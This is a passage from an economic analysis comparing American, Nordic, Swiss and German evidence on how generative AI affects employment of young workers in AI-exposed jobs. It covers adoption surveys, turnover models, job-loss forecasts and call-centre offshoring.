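Workers aged 22 to 25 are at different stages of their careers in different countries. A 23-year-old American graduate has often just started work, while many Swedes of that age are still studying. In Switzerland, young people choose a path at around 15, and about two-thirds take vocational training (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner, 2026, *Generative AI and Career Choices*). They pick one of about 240 occupations and train for three or four years, partly at school and partly at a company. A 23-year-old Swiss office worker may therefore have several years of experience. In the American data, employment of experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI has kept pace with that of other workers. If AI mainly reduces demand for beginners, a study of 22- to 25-year-olds could miss much of the effect in a country with many apprentices.

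The fall in Swiss apprenticeship searches mentioned earlier is the best evidence that young people's choices responded to AI. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) compared daily searches on the national apprenticeship website, by canton and occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. The data ran from January 2021 to June 2023, and the comparison allowed for the season, the occupation and school holidays. Searches fell by about 8 per cent on average. They fell by 18 per cent for occupations made up mainly of routine mental tasks and by 3 per cent for those made up mainly of routine manual ones. They fell by about 15 per cent in the quarter of occupations with the highest requirements in the local language and by 5 per cent in the quarter with the lowest.

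This is a change in supply, meaning who wants the jobs. The number of vacancies that employers posted did not change significantly. The overall 8 per cent figure is less certain, because a before-and-after comparison also captures anything else that changed that winter. The difference between mental and manual occupations is stronger evidence, because searches for the two had followed similar paths before the release. These figures count searches rather than signed contracts, but earlier work by Goller and Wolter found that an increase in searches led to more signed contracts the following year.

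To study why teenagers might avoid these jobs, Gschwendt and colleagues asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents to choose between pairs of imaginary training programmes that differed in pay, automation risk, further training and how much of the work involved AI. The teenagers generally disliked working with AI, girls more than boys. They welcomed more AI if its use stayed moderate and the risk of automation did not rise, and opportunities for further training made them more favourable to it. The choices were hypothetical, though many of the teenagers had just made a similar choice in real life.

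A shift like this affects employment figures slowly. A Swiss teenager who was 15 when ChatGPT came out will turn 22 in about 2029, so these choices can't yet have affected the age group in the American study. In countries where people choose a career at university, the effect could appear sooner.

Employers' demand for workers in Switzerland seems to have weakened. The recruitment portal Jobs.ch analysed 7.3 million advertisements and found just under a third fewer for career starters in 2025 than in the years before generative AI, according to The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters*. The fall was sharpest in occupations exposed to AI. Advertisements for sales, administrative and commercial occupations fell by 20 per cent in 2025, according to the Swiss SME Portal's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026). The Swiss economy was also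 weak, so AI may not be the main cause.

Unfilled apprenticeships can help to show whether young people are avoiding a job or employers want fewer apprentices, since employers struggle to fill places in the first case and applicants struggle to find them in the second. Swiss companies offered around 87,000 apprenticeships in 2025, and 13 per cent of them were still unfilled in August, according to Swissinfo. But the total includes trades that AI barely affects, such as electrical work, so it does not show that teenagers are avoiding jobs exposed to AI. Researchers would need figures by occupation to test that.

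In Germany, employers and unions disagree about why companies are signing fewer apprenticeship contracts. The metalworkers' union IG Metall reports that companies signed 14.3 per cent fewer contracts in IT occupations in 2025 than in 2024, and blames companies for cutting training in a downturn. The chambers of commerce say in DIHK's *Addressing mismatches in the vocational training market with determination* (2025) that many companies want to train apprentices but don't get suitable applications. Both sides have an interest in the explanation. Contracts in core industrial occupations such as mechatronics also fell, by 9.1 per cent, so AI probably accounts for at most part of the fall in IT.

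American data leave the same uncertainty. Dominski and Lee found that unemployment did not rise among young workers in the office and customer service jobs that shrank. This is consistent with fewer young people entering these jobs, but it is unclear whether employers stopped hiring or young people stayed away because they expected AI to take over the work.

### How much could the job mix explain?

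A country's mix of jobs and tasks could make a moderate difference to its total job losses. If AI had the same effect on each exposed job, OpenAI's figures imply that the mix would make American losses more than a quarter larger than European ones. That difference is far too small to explain why AI has a clear effect in one country and none in another.

The best test of whether the mix of occupations explains the gap between Finland and Sweden is the reweighting already described. Lodefalk and colleagues kept the Swedish fall in each occupation but replaced the Swedish occupation shares with Finnish ones. This barely changed the shortfall, so the mix explains little or none of the difference. The test doesn't cover differences in tasks within an occupation, and it can't correct the Swedish study's outdated occupation codes.

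Researchers have not yet run the same test on the United States and the Nordic countries, but a rough calculation suggests that their mixes of jobs would have to be very different to explain the different results. Suppose the exposed group contains some occupations where young people's employment falls by 30 per cent and others where it does not change. A gap of 19 per cent then requires 63 per cent of the group to be in the shrinking occupations, while a gap of 5 per cent requires 17 per cent. The private-sector group in Norway is mostly IT, sales and finance jobs, so a difference that large seems unlikely. Bagnoli and colleagues also found similar gaps at large American and European firms, even though the mix of jobs differs between the two continents, but large firms may resemble one another more than whole economies do.

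Differences in tasks within occupations could explain more, but nobody has measured them well enough to say how much. Researchers would need records of the work people in the same occupation do in each country.

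## Have some countries not adopted AI long enough?

If timing explains the difference, Finland and Norway are where the United States was a year or two ago. They should then be using AI less than the countries with a gap, or for less of their work.

### How many workers and firms use AI

The best comparable figures come from *Mind the Gap* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same questions in mid-2025 and again in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32 per cent in the European countries. Britain had the highest European rate, at 36 per cent, followed by Sweden and the Netherlands, then Germany and France, and finally Italy, at 26 per cent. The gap grew between the two rounds, as the American rate rose by 3.6 percentage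 points and the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by about a point at most.

AI use by firms in the leading European countries is much closer to that in the United States. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight AI technologies. In early 2025, 20 per cent of EU firms did, compared with 42 per cent in Denmark, 38 per cent in Finland and 35 per cent in Sweden, according to a summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

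The American Census Bureau asked a narrower question at the time, about AI used to produce goods or services, and 7 per cent of firms said yes. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. From that ratio, Bick and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of American firms used AI for some purpose, which would put the United States behind Denmark and Finland. The estimate may be too high, since the Census Bureau got 17 per cent when it broadened its question in November 2025.

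Adoption figures also depend on who answers the survey. In *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) surveyed about 15,000 German workplaces and found that the share using generative AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to nearly 25 per cent in 2025. In 2025, 31 per cent of German workers told Bick and colleagues that they used it for their job, some perhaps without their employer's knowledge. For *Firm Data on AI*, the executive survey that Serôdio cites, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned nearly 6,000 senior managers between November 2025 and January 2026. In Germany, 65 per cent said their firm used AI, compared with 78 per cent in the United States, 71 per cent in Britain and 59 per cent in Australia.

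The German figure is two and a half times the official rate for early 2025. Bick and colleagues point out that the American part of the executive survey has too many large firms, and that managers were first asked about their own AI use, which may have influenced their answers about the firm. Comparing countries within one survey is therefore safer than comparing levels across surveys. Use is also rising fast. The official German rate rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

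### Why Americans use it more

Part of the American lead in AI use comes from the mix of workers and firms. Suppose 40 per cent of American workers have office jobs, and 60 per cent of office workers and 20 per cent of other workers use AI. The national rate is then 36 per cent. Suppose that in another country 30 per cent have office jobs, and 50 per cent of office workers and 20 per cent of others use AI, for a national rate of 29 per cent. If that country kept its own mix of jobs but used AI at American rates, its national rate would be 32 per cent. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for 4 points of the 7-point gap, and lower use within office jobs accounts for the other 3.

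Bick and colleagues calculated how far differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size account for the gap in AI adoption. Averaged over both rounds, adoption in the six European countries was 10.9 points lower than in the United States, and these differences account for 6.1 of those points, or 55 per cent. They account for the whole Swedish gap and none of the British one.

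Management accounts for most of the rest of the gap. In the United States, 48 per cent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 24 per cent in France and Italy. Among workers whose employer had provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 per cent of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10 per cent of those who were not. Adding encouragement to the calculation raises the share of the gap explained to more than 95 per cent in five of the six countries and to 67 per cent in Britain. This does not prove that encouragement causes use, because employers may encourage AI where staff already find it useful.

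Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, puts more weight on the workers themselves. He used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 people in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024, when 12 per cent used AI at work. Use ranged from 1.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly a quarter in the most exposed. It increased more steeply with exposure among graduates, people whose work involves more analysis and problem-solving, and those with more say in how their workplace runs, as well as in countries where more people use computers and receive training. The same exposure score therefore corresponds to different levels of AI use in different countries, as the timing explanation requires.

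### Does more use go with fewer jobs?

Bick and colleagues also tested whether employment grew more slowly in the European industries that use AI most, after accounting for each country's and each industry's general growth. Between 2022 and 2025, employment grew about 0.6 percentage points less where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher, but the margin of error runs from roughly 3 points less to 2 points more. They found essentially no relationship across American industries either.

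These results rule out large losses across whole industries, but not losses among young workers. In the American payroll sample, workers aged 22 to 25 were 7.4 per cent of employees in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and a little over half of them held exposed jobs. An 11 per cent fall in those jobs reduces total employment by less than half a per cent, which is far too small for the industry comparison to detect.

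### High adopters with no clear effect

The timing explanation fits the Nordic countries least well. In 2025, 35.4 per cent of Norwegians aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work, the highest rate in Europe, according to Eurostat figures reported by Euronews (2026). The rate was 27.2 per cent in Denmark, 25.1 per cent in Finland and 15 per cent across the EU. Norwegian SciTech News describes the Norwegian figure as a share of workers, but it includes students, pensioners and others without a job, so the rate among workers must be higher.

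Finnish firms have also adopted AI quickly. The share using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55 per cent in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Among firms with at least 100 employees, it was 83 per cent.

Finland has no gap, Norway had none until spring 2025, and the Danish decline does not come from the workplaces that promote chatbots. Sweden has a reported gap, though a slightly smaller share of firms used AI there in 2025 than in Finland. The share of firms or workers using AI therefore doesn't distinguish countries with a gap from those without one.

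### Using AI more, or using it differently

Adoption rates count a manager who uses AI to edit one email a week the same as a call centre that answers customers by chatbot. On the available measures, Americans use AI more intensively than Europeans. In early 2026, Americans spent 5.2 per cent of all work hours using AI, and Bick and colleagues put the European figures between 1.5 and 2.8 per cent. Britain's share of people who use AI is 84 per cent of America's, but its share of work hours spent using AI is only about half of America's.

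Bick and colleagues did not survey Denmark, Finland or Norway, where the comparison matters most. Sweden, the only Nordic country they covered, doesn't fit the adoption explanation well. Swedes spend about half as much of their working time on AI as Americans do, but the reported Swedish shortfall appeared in 2024, no later than when the American within-firm gap became significant.

Reported time savings are also far too small to explain the American gap. Bick and colleagues asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed without it. The answers imply savings of 2.3 per cent of all work hours in the United States and an average of 1.4 per cent in the European countries. Even Americans who had used AI that week saved only 6.1 per cent of their hours. If employers had cut hiring only in line with these savings, young workers probably would not have fallen 19 per cent behind. But workers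 can report only on the AI they use themselves, so their answers leave out colleagues replaced by a chatbot and posts that employers never filled.

There is some evidence that European use is still shallow:

- Of the German workplaces that use generative AI, 90 per cent use generally available tools, and 16 per cent use bought models trained further on their own data. Fewer than half had spent any money on it in the previous financial year, as Friedrich and Kagerl report.
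- About 42 per cent of small and medium-sized European companies use AI or software that manages staff, but in a limited and experimental way, according to a Eurobarometer survey described in Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*.
- Henseke found no detectable effect of AI use in 2024 on whether workers said technology had removed tasks from their job or added new ones.

American executives don't stand out in their own use of AI, though. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.7 hours a week, compared with 1.4 hours in Britain and Germany. Norwegians' use may not be shallow either. In Eurostat's 2025 data, 56 per cent of Norwegians used generative AI, and about 63 per cent of those users had used it for work, compared with 46 per cent of users across the EU.

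The most important difference may be whether people hand tasks over to AI or work on them with its help, since the American declines in employment are concentrated where people hand tasks over. The official surveys do not separate the two. One of Eurostat's eight categories in 2025 combined AI that automates workflows with AI that helps people make decisions, and none was specifically for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Two countries could both report that 40 per cent of firms use AI, even if firms in one use it to replace work and firms in the other use it to speed work up.

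Norway offers some indirect evidence. Hernæs and Kostøl cite interviews, published in 2024, with members of professional unions, who mostly described trying AI out and using it as an aid. When Hernæs and Kostøl rank occupations by how far people use Claude to automate tasks, young Norwegians in the top fifth begin to fall visibly behind in the second half of 2025. The gap is smaller when occupations are ranked by how far people use Claude to assist them. This is what one would expect if people in Norway began using AI to automate tasks later, but the estimates are not statistically significant, and the ranking of occupations is based on Claude's users in general rather than on Norwegian workplaces.

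### Lining up the studies by date

The studies' data also end at different times. The main American figure includes data up to June 2026, a year and a half after the Danish data end. Drawing a straight line between the raw gaps that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for July 2025 and June 2026 gives a rough American figure for the dates in between.

| Country | Study | Data end | Young workers in exposed jobs | American raw gap at that date |
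|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Down in several occupations, but not because of adopting workplaces | Probably below 15% |
| Norway | Facius and Iacono | March 2025 | Small fall, could be zero | Probably below 15% |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | June 2025 | 5.5% behind, within employers | About 15% |
| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | No gap | About 16% |
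| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | No clear gap at ages 21–30, possibly a large one at 22–25 | About 17–18% |
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | 19% behind, raw gap | 19% |

The dates explain only a small part of the contrast with Finland. Comparing the latest American figure with the Finnish result overstates the difference by about 3 points, but a 16-point difference remains after correcting for this. The Swedish figure is a within-firm estimate, so it is not comparable with the raw gaps in the last column.

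Studies whose data end early are more likely to miss a decline, because the Swedish one began only in 2024 and the possible Norwegian one in spring 2025. Norway showed no effect in data to March 2025, but a possible large effect in data to February 2026. A claim that a country has escaped the American pattern should therefore give the month its data end. The Finnish result is good evidence for the first 34 months after ChatGPT's release, but Finnish firms' use of AI jumped afterwards.

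The timing explanation also fits the dates poorly. Norway's possible gap opened about a year after the American within-firm gap became significant, yet Norwegians were not obviously a year behind in using AI. If the explanation is right, the delay would have to come from how employers used AI, which nobody has measured in both countries.

### Institutions can decide when a country adopts

Timing may itself depend on a country's laws and unions, but the evidence for such a link is mixed.

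Regulation could be slowing the adoption of AI. The summary of Eurostat's report lists lack of skills as the barrier firms mention most often, at 70.3 per cent, followed by uncertainty about legal consequences and worries about data protection. European rules could help to explain the gap with the United States, but they can't explain the differences inside Europe. Danish and Italian firms work under the same EU data protection law, yet 42 per cent of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of Italian ones.

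Good English probably helped the Nordic countries adopt generative AI. Henseke cites work by Liu and Wang, who used web traffic and search data from 2024 and found more use of generative AI in countries where more people speak English well. These countries also tend to have good digital infrastructure and educated workforces, so it is uncertain how much language itself contributed. Either way, these advantages should have brought the effects of AI to Finland and Norway early.

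Large firms adopt AI first everywhere. In the United States, 53 per cent of workers at sites with more than 250 employees use it, compared with 26 per cent at sites with fewer than ten. At sites with fewer than ten employees, Americans don't use AI noticeably more than Europeans. A country with many small firms will therefore have lower use. Labour law can contribute to this if stricter dismissal rules apply only above a certain number of staff, which gives some firms a reason to stay below it.

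Worker consultation does not seem to delay adoption much. In the German workplace survey, Friedrich and Kagerl found no significant link between having a works council and using generative AI. Workplaces under an industry-wide pay agreement were slightly less likely to use it, but they expect these workplaces to catch up. They cite earlier research in which firms with collective agreements invested in software somewhat later but not necessarily less in the long run. Henseke finds that workers in jobs exposed to AI are more likely to use it where individual workers have more say in decisions. People may be more willing to try a tool if they helped decide how to use it.

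Labour institutions could most plausibly slow AI adoption through their effect on management. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards performance, promotes on performance rather than length of service, and acts when someone keeps performing badly. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. Dismissal law makes it harder to act on poor performance, and some collective agreements tie pay to length of service, so both could lower an employer's score. But the score no longer predicts AI use once Bick and colleagues account for whether employers encourage AI use and provide tools, and a Finnish employer bound by strong job protection can encourage its staff to use a chatbot as easily as an American one can.

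British executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and American executives expect a cut of 1.2 per cent. German and Australian executives expect smaller effects, and the researchers suggest that more regulated labour markets may be the reason. German executives expect productivity to rise by 0.9 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent in the United States. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, so a firm that can't dismiss surplus staff will report a smaller gain even if it uses AI just as well. The German forecasts could therefore reflect job protection, slower adoption, or both.

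Strong unions and job protection don't seem to have slowed AI adoption much in the Nordic countries. Norway and Finland have both, and their AI use is among the highest in Europe. If these institutions delay adoption anywhere, it is more likely in Germany, France and Italy, where economists have less evidence on how AI affects young workers.

### What data from 2026 and 2027 could show

The American raw gap has grown by a little under half a percentage point a month since ChatGPT's release. If a gap began to open in Finland at the end of 2025 and grew at the same rate, it would reach about 5 per cent by the end of 2026 and 10 per cent by the end of 2027. A 5 per cent gap might be hard to tell from ordinary variation, but a 10 per cent gap should be visible in the Finnish register.

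| Evidence | Expected if timing is the explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish register to the end of 2027 | A gap opens among 22- to 25-year-olds and keeps growing | Still no gap, with well over half of firms using AI |
| Norwegian register to the end of 2026 | The gap since spring 2025 persists and appears outside larger firms too | The gap closes or turns out to be noise |
| Registers in countries that use little AI | No gap yet | A gap as large as in countries that use a lot |
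| Worker surveys in Denmark, Finland and Norway with the questions used in the United States | Fewer hours with AI, and less handing over of tasks | As many hours as in the United States, and still no gap |

Nobody seems to have tested whether young workers in jobs exposed to AI have also fallen behind in countries where few firms use it, which could be the most informative test. In Latvia, 18.5 per cent of firms used AI in 2026, a third of the Finnish rate, according to the national statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026). If young Latvians in exposed jobs have fallen behind by as much as young Americans, something other than firms' use of AI is probably responsible, such as a general freeze in office hiring or managers' expectations of what AI will do.

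Researchers could compare countries by the number of months since AI use reached 2 per cent of work hours in each. They should choose that threshold before they look at the employment figures, because afterwards they can almost always find one that makes the countries' employment curves match.

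## What does the divergence mean for forecasts of job loss?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs concern the United States. Some forecasts predict only what AI will be able to do, though readers often take them as predictions about employment. Companies in Finland, Sweden and the United States can buy the same AI models, yet employment has moved differently in these countries, so forecasts of AI's abilities aren't enough to predict employment.

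### Forecasts of employment

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the warning, Amodei and others expect firms to stop creating posts, then stop refilling vacant ones, and finally replace staff with AI agents.

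American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, which resembles the start of this sequence, but American unemployment has not risen with it. The rate was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true.

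The forecast also requires AI to displace many older workers, whose employment in exposed jobs has so far grown. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the 40 per cent of occupations most exposed to AI held only about 4 per cent of the jobs in the American payroll data. If AI eliminated half of those jobs and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2 percentage points, to a little over 6 per cent, still well below 10 per cent.

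Axios supported the warning by citing layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike. Such announcements are weak evidence because, as Kolko points out in the Brookings review, a chief executive would rather credit AI for job cuts than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

Amodei has since gone back and forth. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people may do the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive. A month later he argued that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment and that he expected none within a year, though he accepted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. McCrory's one-year forecast and Amodei's five-year forecast can both be right, although Lichtenberg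 presents the two men as in tension.

Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption for the American job market. In the most severe, one in five white-collar jobs disappears within four years (Jassem 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

Economists often contrast Amodei's warning with a small estimate of AI's productivity gains by Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the American robot study. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. That is roughly 0.7 per cent over ten years. He argues that most tasks exposed to AI are either worth little or ones AI can't yet do reliably.

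This is a forecast of productivity, and a small gain in productivity does not guarantee small job losses. Suppose AI takes over the work of 5 per cent of workers and does it for 10 per cent less than they cost. The economy saves only 0.5 per cent of its wage bill, but 5 per cent of workers need new jobs.

The most direct forecasts of employment come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, staff of AI companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents made an overall forecast for the American economy, and separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030, and does their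 work as cheaply and reliably as they do.

| Median economist's forecast for the United States in 2030 | Slow progress | Overall expectation | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61.5% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment rate, ages 20 to 24 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% |

Even if AI could do every clerk's job by 2030, the median economist would expect youth unemployment to be only 2 percentage points higher than under slow progress. The economists expected modest effects on growth mainly because earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change the economy. They were much less certain about the long run. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80 per cent of the distribution ran from below 45 per cent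 to almost 65 per cent.

They also found that economists' disagreement about the economy came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

### Forecasts of ability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

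The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person doing the same work. An AI could therefore meet the definition without replacing most workers, because employers would save money by keeping their staff.

The panel's dates may also be too late. Experts expected the best AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success, by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

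The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's entire team of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI does part of the research.

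Neither forecast includes a number of jobs lost. A null result in Finland is therefore no evidence against a forecast that AI will match experts in 2027, and if such AI arrived, a Finnish forecaster could not infer from that how many clerks will lose their jobs. The Finnish result is evidence about what employers do with AI once they have it, which is also what the economists in the survey disagreed about most.

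### When an American estimate would carry over

The American raw gap of 19 per cent is a poor starting point for a forecast elsewhere, because AI may not have caused all of it. Even an estimate that isolated the effect of AI would apply to another country only under four conditions:

- Employers there use AI in a similar way. The share of firms that use it is not enough, because the American declines are concentrated where people hand whole tasks over.
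- Exposed jobs have a similar share of employment and involve similar tasks.
- Staff leave their jobs at a similar rate, because employers who cut hiring shrink only as fast as people leave.
- Demand responds similarly when AI makes a service cheaper. A company that sells support to foreign clients can win more of them, while a municipal office has a fixed number of residents.

Denmark comes closest on the first and third conditions, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that their findings may extend to the United States.

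Bharat Chandar, an economist who worked on the American payroll study, knew of studies from only two countries outside the United States when he reviewed the evidence in *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025). The Nordic studies have since added several more countries, but all of them are rich and have similar economies.

### How turnover delays a loss

A simple model shows how the same fall in hiring can look different in two countries. Suppose that before AI, employers with exposed jobs hire as many people each year as leave, a fraction *d* of their staff. AI then permanently cuts hiring by a share *s*, and nobody is dismissed. The number of staff falls until so few people leave each year that the reduced hiring is enough to replace them. Until then,

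shortfall after *t* years = *s* × (1 − e^(−*dt*))

The term in brackets is the share of the original staff who have left by year *t*. The figures below are invented and assume a 20 per cent cut in hiring in both countries.

| Time since hiring fell | High turnover (20% leave a year) | Low turnover (10% leave a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 years | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 5 years | 12.6% | 7.9% |
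| 10 years | 17.3% | 12.6% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

After three years, the shortfall is 9.0 per cent in the high-turnover country and 5.2 per cent in the low-turnover country, although employers in both have made the same decision. A forecaster who applied the 9.0 per cent to the low-turnover country would overestimate its early job losses. One who saw the 5.2 per cent and concluded that the country had avoided half the losses would also be wrong. The figure that applies to both countries is the cut in hiring, *s*, which equals the shortfall divided by the share of staff who have left.

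If AI also reached the low-turnover country a year later, that country's shortfall at the same date would be 3.6 per cent. Several existing studies are not precise enough to distinguish a shortfall that small from zero.

The model explains differences in total employment better than differences among 22- to 25-year-olds. In any country, about a quarter of workers in this age group grow out of it each year, in addition to those who leave their jobs. Adding this quarter to the two turnover rates gives 45 and 35 per cent a year, and the shortfalls after three years become 14.8 and 13.0 per cent. Low turnover therefore can't explain why Finland shows no gap among its youngest workers. If Finnish employers had cut hiring as much as American ones, the gap should have appeared almost as quickly.

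The model assumes that AI cuts hiring once, by the same share everywhere, but AI keeps improving, and employers may cut hiring more where firing costs are high. It leaves out dismissals, new kinds of job and growth in demand. It also holds the departure rate fixed, although people tend to stay in their jobs when few employers are hiring, as Americans have done since 2022. Fewer departures would slow the decline in both countries.

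### Delay or prevention?

Low turnover only postpones job losses, but employers could prevent them by giving people whose tasks AI takes over other work that is worth paying for. There is some evidence of this in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85 per cent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. But this would also happen in an overstaffed firm that was waiting for some of its workers to leave. The researchers compare the Danish pattern to the early years of other major technologies, when firms invested in training and reorganisation before any results appeared. If the comparison holds, effects on employment could still follow.

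Hiring records would help to tell the two apart. In the model's low-turnover country, employment is only 1.9 per cent lower after a year, but hiring is 20 per cent lower from the first month. If employers are finding their staff useful new work, hiring should stay steady or recover. Kauhanen and Rouvinen counted employees in Finland, and the monthly register they used should also allow a count of new recruits by age and occupation.

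Two other kinds of data would help:

- Firms' sales. If reassigned staff are producing something that customers want, sales should grow along with the wage bill. If the firm is merely keeping them on, sales will stay flat until people leave.
- The pay of reassigned workers who change employer. Another firm has no reason to pay for work that the first one invented to keep someone busy.

Researchers would also need to look at the jobs people move into. Suppose a bank moves three clerks into compliance posts that it would otherwise have filled with graduates. The clerks keep their jobs, but the bank hires three fewer graduates. German factories seem to have done something similar when they introduced robots.

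### A recession after a long delay

In the model, employers in both countries still have more staff than they want after three years. The surplus is 14.8 per cent of the original workforce in the low-turnover country and 11.0 per cent in the high-turnover country. If a recession then made it worthwhile to pay for dismissals, employers in the low-turnover country would have more jobs to cut, so a country whose jobs had seemed safest could suffer the largest sudden loss.

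This is plausible because the US industries now most exposed to AI cut their older workers after both the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions. Whether European employers would do the same depends on the law and public money. Short-time work schemes could postpone the cuts again, but they would then be paying people to wait for work that may not return.

A null result from years of steady growth therefore gives forecasters little evidence about how employers will behave when they next have to cut costs quickly.

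### Chatbots and agents

Almost all the estimates in the national studies describe the effects of chatbots, because most of the data end before 2026. A person has to check a chatbot's drafts and decide what to do next, whereas an employer can hand far more of a job to an AI agent.

Coding agents became much more useful in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue. They also shortened their estimates of the time it takes for the length of task AI can complete to double, from about five and a half months to four or four and a half. At the four-month rate, the length grows eightfold in a year. Kolko writes in the review for Brookings that even solid findings about current models could soon be obsolete.

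AI agents could raise *s*, the cut in hiring in the model. If it rose from 20 to 40 per cent after three years, the shortfall in the low-turnover country would reach 14 per cent after six years. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected 9 per cent.

The American raw gap shows no sign of such a jump so far, and it widened slightly more slowly in the eleven months to June 2026 than before. But many firms had only just begun to use agents, and employers need time to change their hiring plans. Data for late 2026 and 2027 will be a better guide to the effect of agents than anything economists have published.

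### Call centres

National studies assume that jobs in one country depend little on what happens in another. This assumption fails for call centres because companies can move the work abroad, so a customer in Ohio may speak to someone in Manila.

Worldwide, call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. It has been lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's release, but has since stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general downturn an unlikely cause, but does not rule out causes specific to call centres, such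 as clients cutting their support budgets.

However, Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures cover more than call centres, and the trade association that published them has an interest in making the industry look healthy. The association has also lowered its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The new target requires growth of about 4 per cent a year, close to the recent rate, so the cut may only correct an overly ambitious plan.

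AI could be cutting call-centre jobs worldwide while moving work to the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. In the invented example below, a company employs 500 call-centre staff in the United States and 500 in the Philippines. AI reduces the number of staff the company needs by a fifth and makes it easier to serve American customers from Manila.

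| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 250 | −50% |
| Philippines | 500 | 550 | +10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |

An American study would find a loss two and a half times as large as the real one, and a Philippine study would find a gain. Averaging the two countries' percentages gives the right answer here only because they started with equal numbers of staff. The error could also go the other way. If a company automated its foreign call centre first, its home country would show no effect. This could happen in any country that buys much of its customer service from abroad.

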